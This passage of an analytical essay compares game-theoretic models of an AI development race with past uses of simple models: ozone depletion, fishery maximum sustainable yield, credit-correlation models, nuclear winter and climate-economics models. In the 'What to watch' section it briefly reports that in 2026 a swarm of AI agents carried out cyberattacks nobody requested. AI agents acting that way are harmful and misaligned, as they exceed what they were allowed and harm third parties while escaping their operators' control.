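Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest how to design disclosure. Amodei's embedded evaluators would mainly check conduct, such as whether a company keeps its safety commitments. If they tell rivals about broken commitments but not how far ahead each company is, they help sustain pacing while revealing little that would tempt a close rival to cut corners. The older models are a reason to be careful about publishing rankings, but not to keep evaluators out.

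The reversal about rivalry has a different cause. When β rises from 10% to 15% in the example, two racing firms mostly cancel out each other's gains. Racing together is then worth less, so the hazard at which they can sustain pacing falls from 5% to 2.5%. The other three models have a prize at the end, and players take more risks to get it when the gap between winning and losing is larger.

This matters for proposals to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise to donate part of any enormous AI profits to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If companies pledge half and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses 48% safety instead of 30%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same pledge doesn't change the speed firms choose, because it shrinks profits by the same factor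 at every speed and the firms care only about profits.

### Who can prevent the disaster

In all four models, players are more cautious when the disaster would be worse, but the reverse is true in a fifth. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) has two players decide when to deploy AI in a race that is already under way and in which the winner takes nearly everything. If one waits, the other deploys, and both face the same risk of ruin. Each player's expected harm from ruin is therefore the same whether it deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan finds that players deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so, and that they do this under a wider range of conditions as the disaster gets worse.

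In all five models, disaster harms every player, so that can't by itself explain the reversal. The models differ in whether one player's restraint makes disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the frontier stops advancing when the leader stops. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and do so safely. In Tan's model, the rival always deploys something equally dangerous. A minister who hears that fear of catastrophe won't make any company stop should ask how close the nearest competitor is and how careful it would be.

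### Four models or two?

Agreement among models is weak evidence when they share assumptions, and three of these four are close relatives. Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information is what Emery-Xu and colleagues' becomes when m is infinite. Roussel and colleagues present the freedom to make catastrophe much worse than defeat as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But if we rescale their payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, their W and C combine into a single enmity:

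e = W / (1 + C)

Their σ is 1/m, so it only adds luck to who wins. The remaining new feature is that states choose between two levels of safety instead of from a continuous range.

That change affects the main result. Take two equal states with m = 10 and C = 1.6, where a mutual pause is just stable. The enmity is about 0.38. If a state can shave off a small amount of safety, ε, it loses ε/2, because it wins half the time, and gains mε/4 in its chance of winning, which is worth e × s. The two balance when

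s = 2 / (m × e) = 0.52

When states can choose any level of safety, both cut theirs to 52%, so the pause fails and the chance of disaster is 48%. Complete safety requires C to be at least 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium when capabilities are public, so there is no Trust world either. A pause is much easier to sustain if small violations are impossible. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice by arguing that governments really decide this way, but a government can also sign a pause and quietly break part of it.

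The table therefore contains about two independent models, not four. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a separate check. Its players copy successful strategies instead of reasoning about rivals, and in the main version an unsafe developer risks only its own setback. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, players adopt safe development on their own when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better even for the group. Individual and collective interests conflict only between these two thresholds, and regulation helps only there. Han and colleagues report that these results also hold when players share the setback.

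The claim that enough danger produces restraint without any rules thus holds even when two assumptions shared by the four models are dropped. But all of them still assume that the players agree on how large the danger is. A firm that puts the yearly hazard at 2% and a rival that puts it at 12% would act according to different rows of Fudenberg and Koh's results. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs as a topic for future work.

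### What to watch

Amodei (2026) called in November for a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, whether the firms are heading for pacing or for a permanent race. Watching whether rivals slow down during those weeks would therefore settle little. If they slow down after drawing level, that favours the pacing equilibrium, while if they keep going, that favours the racing one or the Subversion world.

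Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits and loses its lead, whereas Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. If companies agree on limits that preserve each company's position, this model does not explain their restraint, and Karpf's suspicion of self-policing becomes more plausible.

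Disclosing how close two companies are would be a cleaner test of these models. When evaluators reveal that the companies are nearly level, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that both will cut safety work, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the news gives them no new reason to. Embedded evaluators could record how long each company tests its AI systems before release and check whether that time falls after such reports.

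Tan's model implies that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and Amodei gave this as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic's six-week delay counts somewhat against the model, but it was far from a halt, it involved only one company, and Anthropic may have had other motives.

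## What happened when people acted on simple models that could later be checked?

Checking a model against events gives stronger evidence than checking whether it agrees with other models. Governments and companies have sometimes acted on a simple model and later found out how accurate it was. Three of the best-documented cases concern the ozone layer, fishing and mortgage finance. These are famous cases, not a representative sample, so they can't show how often simple models succeed, but the reasons for success and failure are unusually clear.

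### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that companies then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground and barely dissolve in rain, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

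Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

These reactions give back the chlorine atom, which can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland also estimated how much CFC would build up. If companies release P tonnes a year and the gas lasts τ years on average, the amount in the air, A, follows

dA/dt = P − A/τ

and levels off at A = P × τ. In 1974 the air held about five years' production, and they put τ between 40 and 150 years. Steady production would therefore raise the amount to between 8 and 30 times its 1974 level. If production then stopped, the amount would take between 28 and 104 years to halve.

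They calculated τ with a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and ignores latitude and season. Other scientists added more reactions to such models to estimate eventual ozone loss. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, gives the early prediction as a 7–13% loss over a century.

In March 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays, leaving refrigerators alone. Meanwhile, the National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual loss:

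| Year of report | Eventual ozone loss if CFC use continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) mentions a British government report that doubted the significance of such estimates of ozone depletion. Reason points out that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase, because other gases such as methane could offset the effect of CFCs.

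Most of these revisions followed new measurements of reaction rates, so the uncertainty behind them was in the parameter values. Molina and Rowland had already warned that scientists had only a rough idea of how much hydroxyl the stratosphere contains, which matters because hydroxyl frees chlorine from a harmless compound.

The larger error was in the structure of the models. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and they wrote that scientists knew essentially nothing about chlorine's reactions with solid particles. *A Hole in the Sky* links the Antarctic ozone hole to polar clouds, whose ice particles speed up ozone destruction. Two compounds that normally hold chlorine in a harmless form react with each other on the ice and release chlorine, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. None of the Academy's estimates allowed for this. More accurate reaction rates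 would not have revealed the hole either, because a column that represents the global average cannot show a loss over one region.

According to a timeline from the University at Albany, Shigeru Chubachi measured low ozone over Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica in October 1982. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 international assessment, still included one-dimensional calculations of long-run ozone loss.

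In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They also agreed to review the science every few years, and later amendments brought a near-complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. This result also comes from a model, but the scientists could compare their model with decades of measurements.

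The case for banning CFC sprays didn't depend on either the 7.5% or the 16.5% figure, though sceptics can fairly criticise anyone who treated them as forecasts. Every estimate showed that CFCs reduce ozone, and even a small loss mattered. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cites an Academy prediction that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer. A 2% loss, the bottom of the 1984 range, would therefore cause 24,000 to 60,000 cases. The ban cost little by comparison, because pumps and other propellants were already available.

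The decision was also partly lucky, since the missing reactions could have made CFCs less harmful instead of more. But the ban was reasonable on the evidence of 1978, before anyone knew about the ozone hole. The government could have lifted it at little loss if CFCs had turned out to be harmless, while each year of delay would have added gas that stays in the air for decades.

A government that had based its CFC policy on the Academy's estimates of ozone loss would have done worse. The estimate fell to its lowest point in 1984, just as the ozone hole was appearing, and the CFC market was growing again in the 1980s, according to the University at Albany's timeline.

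### The largest catch

The standard toy model of a fishery comes from the American biologist Milner Schaefer, who published it in 1954:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

B is the weight of the fish stock, K is the weight it would reach without fishing, r is the growth rate of a small stock and C is the yearly catch. A stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed, and also when it is crowded. It grows fastest at half of K, where its yearly growth is

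r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4

This is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch a fleet could take every year indefinitely. If r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 (in thousands of tonnes, say), the MSY is 100.

Diplomats adopted maximum sustained yield (MSY) before Schaefer published his equation. *Maximum sustained yield* (Finley and Oreskes, 2013) describes how the US State Department used it as a tool of foreign policy between 1949 and 1958. Officials feared that countries allowed to restrict fishing off their coasts might also restrict the passage of warships, so a rule that let everyone fish up to a scientific maximum suited them. Some scientists also believed that fishing was good for a stock because it removed old, slow-growing fish, according to the historian Carmel Finley, quoted in Environment Hawai'i's *Challenging the Dogma of MSY*. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes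 MSY, and Tsikliras and Froese (2019) report that the vast majority of regional fishery bodies have adopted it.

Schaefer's equation leaves out the ages of the fish, the species they eat or are eaten by, and changes in the ocean. The FAO, the UN's food agency, describes models of this type as treating the population as a black box in which a given amount of fishing always eventually produces the same yield.

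Even if the equation is exactly right, a manager can ruin a fishery by getting K wrong. Suppose the manager overestimates K by a fifth, at 1,200. The MSY then appears to be 120, and the manager makes this a fixed quota. The real stock never grows by more than 100 a year, so it shrinks by at least 20 every year until it is gone:

| Years of fishing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
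| Stock | 1,000 | 690 | 558 | 457 | 334 | 76 |

For the first 13 years, the stock's decline slows from 120 a year to 20, much as the manager would expect if the stock were settling at its supposed target of 600. But the stock drops below 600 after about eight years and keeps falling until the last fish disappear in the 26th year.

This mistake is easy to make because managers learn little about K from light fishing. A yearly catch of 20 lowers the stock by 5% if K is 1,000 and by 4% if K is 1,200, and that difference is too small to show in catch records. Managers can estimate the maximum reliably only after fleets have fished hard enough to risk exceeding it.

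The same equation is much safer to use if the fleet takes 20% of the stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, so that the catch falls when the stock does. In the long run this also gives a stock of 500 and a catch of 100. If the manager overestimates the stock by a fifth, the fleet takes 24% of the true stock, which settles at 400 and gives a catch of 96. The error reduces the catch by 4% instead of destroying the fishery. *The persistence of a concept* (2012), an essay on international fishing law, argues that MSY contributed to unsustainable fishing by directing attention to catches rather than fishing effort.

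MSY's record is more mixed than the publisher's summary of Finley's *All the Fish in the Sea* suggests. The summary blames MSY for the collapse of many fisheries, and the book traces its failures to its political origins. In 1970 Peru's fleet caught about 12 million tonnes of anchoveta, although scientists had put the maximum sustainable catch at about 10 million. After a warm El Niño, the catch fell to about 2 million tonnes in 1973. Overfishing and El Niño both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Off Newfoundland, Canadian managers aimed to catch a smaller share of the cod stock than MSY would allow. But they overestimated the stock so badly that the fleet took more than twice the intended share, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. Fishing a fixed share therefore doesn't protect a stock from large errors in estimating its size. In the worked example, doubling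 the share to 40% would also drive the stock towards zero.

Biologists had seen these problems much earlier. In 1973, Gulland and Boerema warned in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* that the simple concept is an inadequate guide when the biology is complex. They suggested alternatives such as the replacement yield, the catch that leaves this year's stock unchanged. In the example, the replacement yield at a stock of 300 would be 84. In 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin wrote a mock epitaph for MSY. He argued that it put stocks at too much risk, ignored other species and differences between local populations, and counted the benefits of fishing but not the costs.

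Governments changed the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) rule rather than abandoning it. The 1976 US fisheries act replaced MSY with "optimum yield", which McEvoy calls slippery and ill-defined. Managers could then set the catch below or above MSY for economic and social reasons. Congress ruled out catches above MSY in 1996. A 1995 UN agreement made the fishing rate that gives MSY a limit instead of a target. The European Union still aimed to bring stocks to MSY levels by 2015, a commitment that Kell and Fromentin (2006) discuss in *The Illusion of MSY*.

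Defenders of MSY answer that Schaefer's original concept was sound ecology and that its substitutes have worked no better. This is persuasive if managers treat MSY as a limit and set quotas below it. In the example, a manager who wrongly estimates the MSY at 120 but sets the quota at three-quarters of that, or 90, ends up with a stable stock of about 660. This gives up a tenth of the possible catch but protects the fishery from the error that destroyed it before.

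### One number for a pool of loans

Banks that pool loans need to know how likely the borrowers are to default together. David Li, a statistician who had trained as an actuary, proposed a method in 2000. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treats a company's default like a person's death and asks how long each company will survive. Actuaries already had a tool for couples, because losing a spouse raises a person's own risk of dying. This tool is a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. With the Gaussian copula, the chance that two loans both default by a given date is

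P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p₁), Φ⁻¹(p₂); ρ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each loan defaults, Φ⁻¹ turns a chance into a position on the bell curve, Φ₂ is the two-variable version of that curve, and ρ is the correlation. Li took each company's chance of default from market prices, partly because they react faster than credit ratings.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) uses an example with two loans to show how banks made safe investments out of risky ones. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and the bank sells two claims on the pair. The junior claim bears the first loss, so the senior claim loses money only if both loans default. The chance of that is 1% if the correlation between the loans is 0, 2.2% if it is 0.3, 3.2% if it is 0.5 and 10% if it is 1. With a low correlation, the senior claim is much safer than either loan.

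A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a large pool, and users of the simplest models gave every pair of loans the same correlation. Oldrich Vasicek, who built the first model of this family between 1987 and 1991, found a formula for a large pool of identical loans:

P(share in default ≤ x) = Φ([√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)] / √ρ)

It gives these chances that more than a fifth of the loans default:

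| Chance that each loan defaults | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.6% | 16.6% |

The average loss is the same across each row, but the chance of a disaster varies widely.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed 114 people in and around this market. In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2013), they describe two groups of users. Investment banks used these models to price CDOs and hedge against losses on them. Rating agencies used them to decide how much of a pool deserved the top rating, AAA. Standard & Poor's introduced its version in November 2001.

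The model did not explain why defaults cluster or when the clustering gets worse. A Gaussian copula also tends to make extreme losses too rare. But the costliest omission came from how the agencies applied the model to mortgages. Banks first pooled mortgages and sold claims on them, then pooled the riskier middle claims from many such deals into new CDOs. In Vasicek's formula, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out in a large pool, so the pool's losses depend only on a common factor, such as the state of the economy. Middle claims on similar pools should therefore fail together, with a correlation close to 1.

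Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 for mortgage CDOs. According to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), the figure probably came from the agency's existing assumption about companies in the same industry. An interviewee told MacKenzie that 0.5 would have made the CDOs unprofitable to create, but he doesn't conclude that the agency chose 0.3 to win business. The figure looked cautious at the time, since one study of mortgage losses between 1995 and 2002 had found a correlation of 0.06. But those years included only one fairly mild recession, and house prices rose almost throughout.

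Coval and colleagues show how pooling a second time magnifies errors. In their example of two loans with uncorrelated defaults, the junior claim fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools it with the junior claim on an independent pair, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, but that would rise to 19% if the two junior claims always failed together. In their larger simulation, raising the loans' five-year chance of default from 5% to 7.5% lowers one repackaged claim from AAA to BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

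Issuance of these repackaged CDOs reached $307.7 billion in 2006. When American house prices fell, mortgage defaults rose across the country at once. By October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put losses on the repackaged CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its estimate of $1.4 trillion. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had been rated AAA.

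*Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article (Salmon, 2009), blamed Li's formula for bringing down the financial system. MacKenzie and Spears reject this in their companion paper, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2013). The rating agencies mostly used older, single-period models, not Li's. The derivatives departments that did use Li's approach lost a lot of money, but not enough to sink a large bank. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, which other departments had often built and analysed. This clears Li of most of the blame, but not the practice of reducing a pool's joint risk to a few correlation numbers, which the older models shared.

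Judgement outside the model made things worse. Griffin and Tang compared a rating agency's model output with its published ratings and found that the agency often made the AAA portion larger than the model supported.

The interviews also show that the experts did not simply believe the model. Of the five modellers who gave MacKenzie and Spears an opinion of it before the crisis, four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The fifth, who was the most junior, came closest to defending it. The modellers knew, for example, that a correct model would give the same correlation for every layer of a CDO, whereas market prices always implied a higher correlation for the safest layer.

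Banks kept using the model for institutional reasons. Traders at different banks could negotiate by quoting a correlation, which worked only if everyone used much the same model. Risk controllers used it to judge whether a trade was properly hedged. Above all, if a valuation came from the market-standard model, accountants would let a trader record the expected profit on a ten-year deal on the first day, which raised that year's bonus. A modeller with a better model would have hedged differently from everyone else, and might have lost money for years before being proved right. J.P. Morgan's staff developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only after its competitors had.

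Pfleiderer's chameleon models depend on people applying a conclusion without enough criticism. The Gaussian copula did face criticism, including from its own builders, but this changed little because no bank could gain by being the only one to act on it. When the model could no longer reproduce market prices in 2007 and 2008, banks adjusted its assumption about how much lenders recover after a default and kept using it. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* cites a report by banking supervisors which found that 83% of the banks that modelled operational risk with copulas used the Gaussian version.

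### What separated the good decision from the bad ones

| | Ozone | Fishing | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right: CFCs destroy ozone | Right: a stock can sustain some fishing, but not too much | Right: senior claims are safer than the loans beneath them |
| Size | Estimates ranged from 2% to 16.5%, and none foresaw the hole | Maximum catch often too high | Risk of AAA claims far too low |
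| Cost of too much caution | Dearer spray cans | A smaller catch | Fewer and dearer loans |
| Cost of too little caution | Decades of extra ultraviolet light | A collapsed stock | A financial crisis |
| Chance to correct | Direct measurements and regular reviews, but CFCs last for decades | New quotas each year, but misleading early signs | Daily prices, but no reward for acting on them |
| Who gained from misuse | CFC makers, from low estimates | Fleets and fishing nations, from high quotas | Banks, traders and rating agencies, from low correlations |

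All three models got the direction right, but that was enough only for the ozone decision. The aerosol ban made sense whether the eventual ozone loss was 2% or 16.5%. A fixed fishing quota set at the estimated maximum sustainable yield destroys the stock if the estimate is even slightly too high. Credit ratings needed still more precision, because the ten investment grades cover yearly default rates from only 0.02% to 0.75%, according to Coval and colleagues.

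Governments used the ozone models as a reason for restraint, whereas fishery managers and banks used theirs as permission to take more. People with permission tend to go right up to the limit, so an error in the limit causes harm straight away. They can also profit from finding errors. Some of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had run optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn AAA ratings, and the highest-yielding loans were generally the ones that the market considered riskiest. CFC makers couldn't change the chemistry by lobbying against the ozone estimates, but the banks' use of their model helped to make its estimates false, because the resulting demand for mortgages pushed aside the cautious investors who used to examine them.

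The same distinction applies to toy models of AI risk. Jones's safety budget is a reason for restraint, and if it is too high, a government wastes money. Bostrom's cut-off risk would work like a fixed quota if a company treated it as permission to launch. The company would have a reason to choose inputs that raise the cut-off, such as a very long life after AI, and to underestimate its own probability of catastrophe. Fishery managers learned from collapsed stocks to keep a margin below the limit, but nobody could learn that way from human extinction.

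## What happens when the predicted disaster cannot be observed in advance?

Nuclear war and climate change pose nearly the same problem as AI catastrophe. Scientists can't start a nuclear war to see what it does to the climate, and governments can't wait for several degrees of warming before deciding how much carbon to burn.

### Smoke and sunlight

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight smoke would block if a nuclear war burned a million square kilometres of forest. According to a feature in Physics Today, nobody had quantified the effect before. The best-known study, called TTAPS after the initials of its five writers, followed in December 1983. The astronomer Carl Sagan was one of the five.

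In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) combined models that scientists had used to study volcanic eruptions. The first model gave the amount of dust and smoke for a war scenario, the second followed the particles as they stuck together and fell, and the third calculated the temperature in a single column of air. In simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light levels fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. The column had no winds, seasons or sea, and Turco and colleagues acknowledged that warmth from the oceans might make the cooling about 30% smaller inland and 70% smaller on the coasts.

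A simplified version of the physics shows why the amount of smoke matters so much:

share of sunlight reaching the ground = exp(−τ), where τ = kM/A

M is the weight of the smoke, A is the area it covers and k is the amount of light each gram absorbs. In a 1985 report, the US National Research Council used 180 million tonnes of smoke as its baseline for a large war, and considered anything from 20 to 650 million plausible. If 180 million tonnes gives a τ of 3, the results are:

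| Smoke (million tonnes) | Sunlight reaching the ground |
|---|---|
| 20 | 72% |
| 90 | 22% |
| 180 | 5% |
| 650 | 0.002% |

M, the mass of smoke left in the atmosphere, is the amount of fuel in the target areas multiplied by the share that burns, the smoke produced per tonne burned, and the share of smoke that rain does not wash out. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, M could be wrong by a factor of 16.

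### The threshold

TTAPS also modelled a war of only 100 megatons, with 1,000 bombs aimed at city centres, where there is most to burn. The cooling was almost as severe as in the 5,000-megaton war. Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting arsenals below the level that could conceivably cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

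The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper. Sagan described it in *Parade* on 30 October 1983, and a conference in Washington presented it the next day, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the study. The conference organisers had hired a public relations firm. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one person involved in the publicity thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters who could not cover it freely needed something else to write about.

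Researchers soon tested the result with three-dimensional models, which include winds. In 1984 Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson found in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* that continental interiors could still drop well below freezing within days in any season. But their model held the smoke in place for one to three weeks. By 1986 Thompson and Schneider were using a model in which winds carried the smoke and rain removed it. In that model, summer temperatures over land in the northern mid-latitudes fell by roughly 10 to 15 °C on average, compared with about 35 °C in TTAPS.

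Thompson and Schneider concluded in *Foreign Affairs* that human extinction was now very improbable and that the evidence did not support a threshold for climate catastrophe. The simplified equation has no threshold either, since the light fades smoothly as smoke increases. They still considered nuclear war dangerous for bystanders. A modest drop in summer temperatures can ruin a harvest, and an international scientific review had warned in 1985 that famine could kill more people than the explosions.

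### The dispute moves to the fires

Later modeling also overturned the milder result. The models of 1986 represented the upper atmosphere poorly and covered only weeks or months. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model that included the upper atmosphere and the ocean. In their simulation, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it above the rain, where it stayed for years. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average and was still 4 °C colder after a decade. For comparison, the last ice age was about 5 °C colder than the twentieth century.

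The 150 million tonnes is an input to the model, however, and disagreement now centres on such inputs. Robock's group has also studied a war between India and Pakistan, assuming that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a burning suburb and found that far less soot would get that high, so the climate would hardly change. Robock's group replied that the suburb contained too little fuel to represent a dense Asian city.

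Real fires have tested whether smoke rises high enough to linger, which is one step in the nuclear winter prediction. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke could disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it, so the cooling was local. But in 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires rose from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as the sun heated it, much as Robock's model implies. Those fires put only about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and neither case shows how much smoke a burning city would produce.

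In 2021 the US Congress asked for a new assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews existing research and concludes that nobody can give precise outcomes for a particular war, because uncertainties compound all the way from the war to its economic effects, and data and tested models are lacking. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up its own panel, with Britain, France and Russia voting against. The panel has 21 members, and the last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel's report is due in 2027.

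### What governments did with nuclear winter

The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest account, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found that the nuclear winter research had little effect on American arms policy. President Reagan mentioned the danger in a 1985 interview, comparing it to the summer that never came after a volcanic eruption in the early nineteenth century. But the following month his Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for existing policy, including new weapons and missile defence. Sagan had used the same science to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Both sides accepted that nuclear winter was possible but disagreed about what would make war less likely, which no climate model addresses.

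Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to the Soviet leadership. He signed the treaties, so his testimony is direct, but he gave it more than a decade later and also had economic and political reasons to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, still well above Sagan's threshold. The models' clearest effect was on the lower steps of policy weight, where they got officials' attention and some research money.

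### An equation for climate damage

Economists who model climate change have had far more influence on rules. The best-known model is DICE, which William Nordhaus began building in 1989. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. Leaving out some detail, its core is four equations:

output = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

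emissions = σ × output before losses × (1 − μ)

eventual warming from CO₂ = 3 °C × log₂(CO₂ now / CO₂ in 1765)

damage: Ω = 0.003467 × T²

A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour, σ is emissions per unit of output, and T is warming in °C. Governments choose μ, the share of emissions to prevent, and Λ is the cost of preventing them. Stopping all emissions would have cost 11% of output in 2020 but would cost only 2.7% in 2100, because clean technology gets cheaper. A computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that maximizes total well-being, with later well-being discounted.

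Barrage and Nordhaus's damage equation implies a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming. They took 1.6 points from a review of published studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points and 0.5 points from their own judgement about what the studies leave out. In their 2023 working paper, they put a "warning label" on the equation at high temperatures because they had fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C. The label is necessary because the equation implies that the world would lose only half its output at 12 °C.

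### The optimum moves

DICE's estimate of optimal warming has fallen considerably. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues replaced parts of the 2016 version one at a time, leaving Nordhaus's discounting until last.

| Version | Optimal warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 3.5 °C |
| With newer climate equations | Just under 3 °C |
| And damage of 6.7% of output at 3 °C, instead of 2.1% | 2.2 °C |
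| And all other updates | 2.0 °C |
| And the median expert's views on discounting | 1.4 °C |
| DICE-2023 | 2.6 °C |

Better physics accounts for about half a degree of the change. Most of the rest comes from the damage estimate and from discounting, which is partly a moral choice, as it was in the dispute over the Stern Review. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, by Hänsel and colleagues, used a survey of 173 experts on discounting and found that staying below 2 °C was optimal under about three-quarters of the experts' views. That paper and DICE-2023 both use modern climate equations, but their damage estimates at 3 °C differ by a factor of two.

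In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, Nordhaus (2018) compared what the 1992 version of his DICE model projected for 2015 with what happened. The model projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the actual concentration was 400. It projected 1.16 °C of warming, compared with the actual 0.85 °C, and its projection of world output was about a quarter too low. This comparison could not test the model's damage equation, because nobody can observe what world output would have been without warming.

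The exact optimum also matters less than one might expect from the debate over it. In DICE-2023, the optimal policy makes the world $120 trillion richer in present value than current policy does, and holding warming below 2 °C makes it $107 trillion richer. The stricter target therefore achieves about 90% of the possible gain, even on Nordhaus's assumptions. A minister who trusted the model could safely choose either 2.0 or 2.6 °C, since the gain from either over current policy is much larger than the difference between them.

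### Weitzman's tail

The economist Martin Weitzman thought all of these calculations looked in the wrong place. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that unlikely extreme warming could outweigh everything else in the sum. His argument has three steps:

1. Scientists must estimate from limited data how far the climate could warm, so they are also unsure how spread out the possibilities are. This gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.
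2. On the usual assumptions about the curvature of utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption multiplies these two things and adds up the results. With a fat tail, the sum is infinite.

Suppose a disaster cuts consumption to exp(−y) of its normal level, and the curvature of utility, η, is 2. The value of an extra unit of consumption is then proportional to exp(2y), which rises 22,000-fold between y = 5 and y = 10. If the tail is fat and the probability falls as 1/y⁴, the probability drops only 16-fold over that range, so each step further out adds more to the expected value than the last, and the total is infinite. If the probability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it falls by a factor of about 20 million billion and the total stays finite. Weitzman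 called the fat-tailed result the dismal theorem. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. He suggested capping the loss using something like the value of a statistical life, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. The tail must be fat, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption nears zero, yet people do not pay unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks of death. He argued that the same reasoning would apply to asteroids and dangerous biotechnology, and that no society could devote all its resources to each of them. He also ran his DICE model with extreme settings and found a catastrophe only when warming was very sensitive to carbon, damages were very high and governments failed to respond. Weitzman answered that climate change differs from asteroids because its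 bad outcomes are far more probable.

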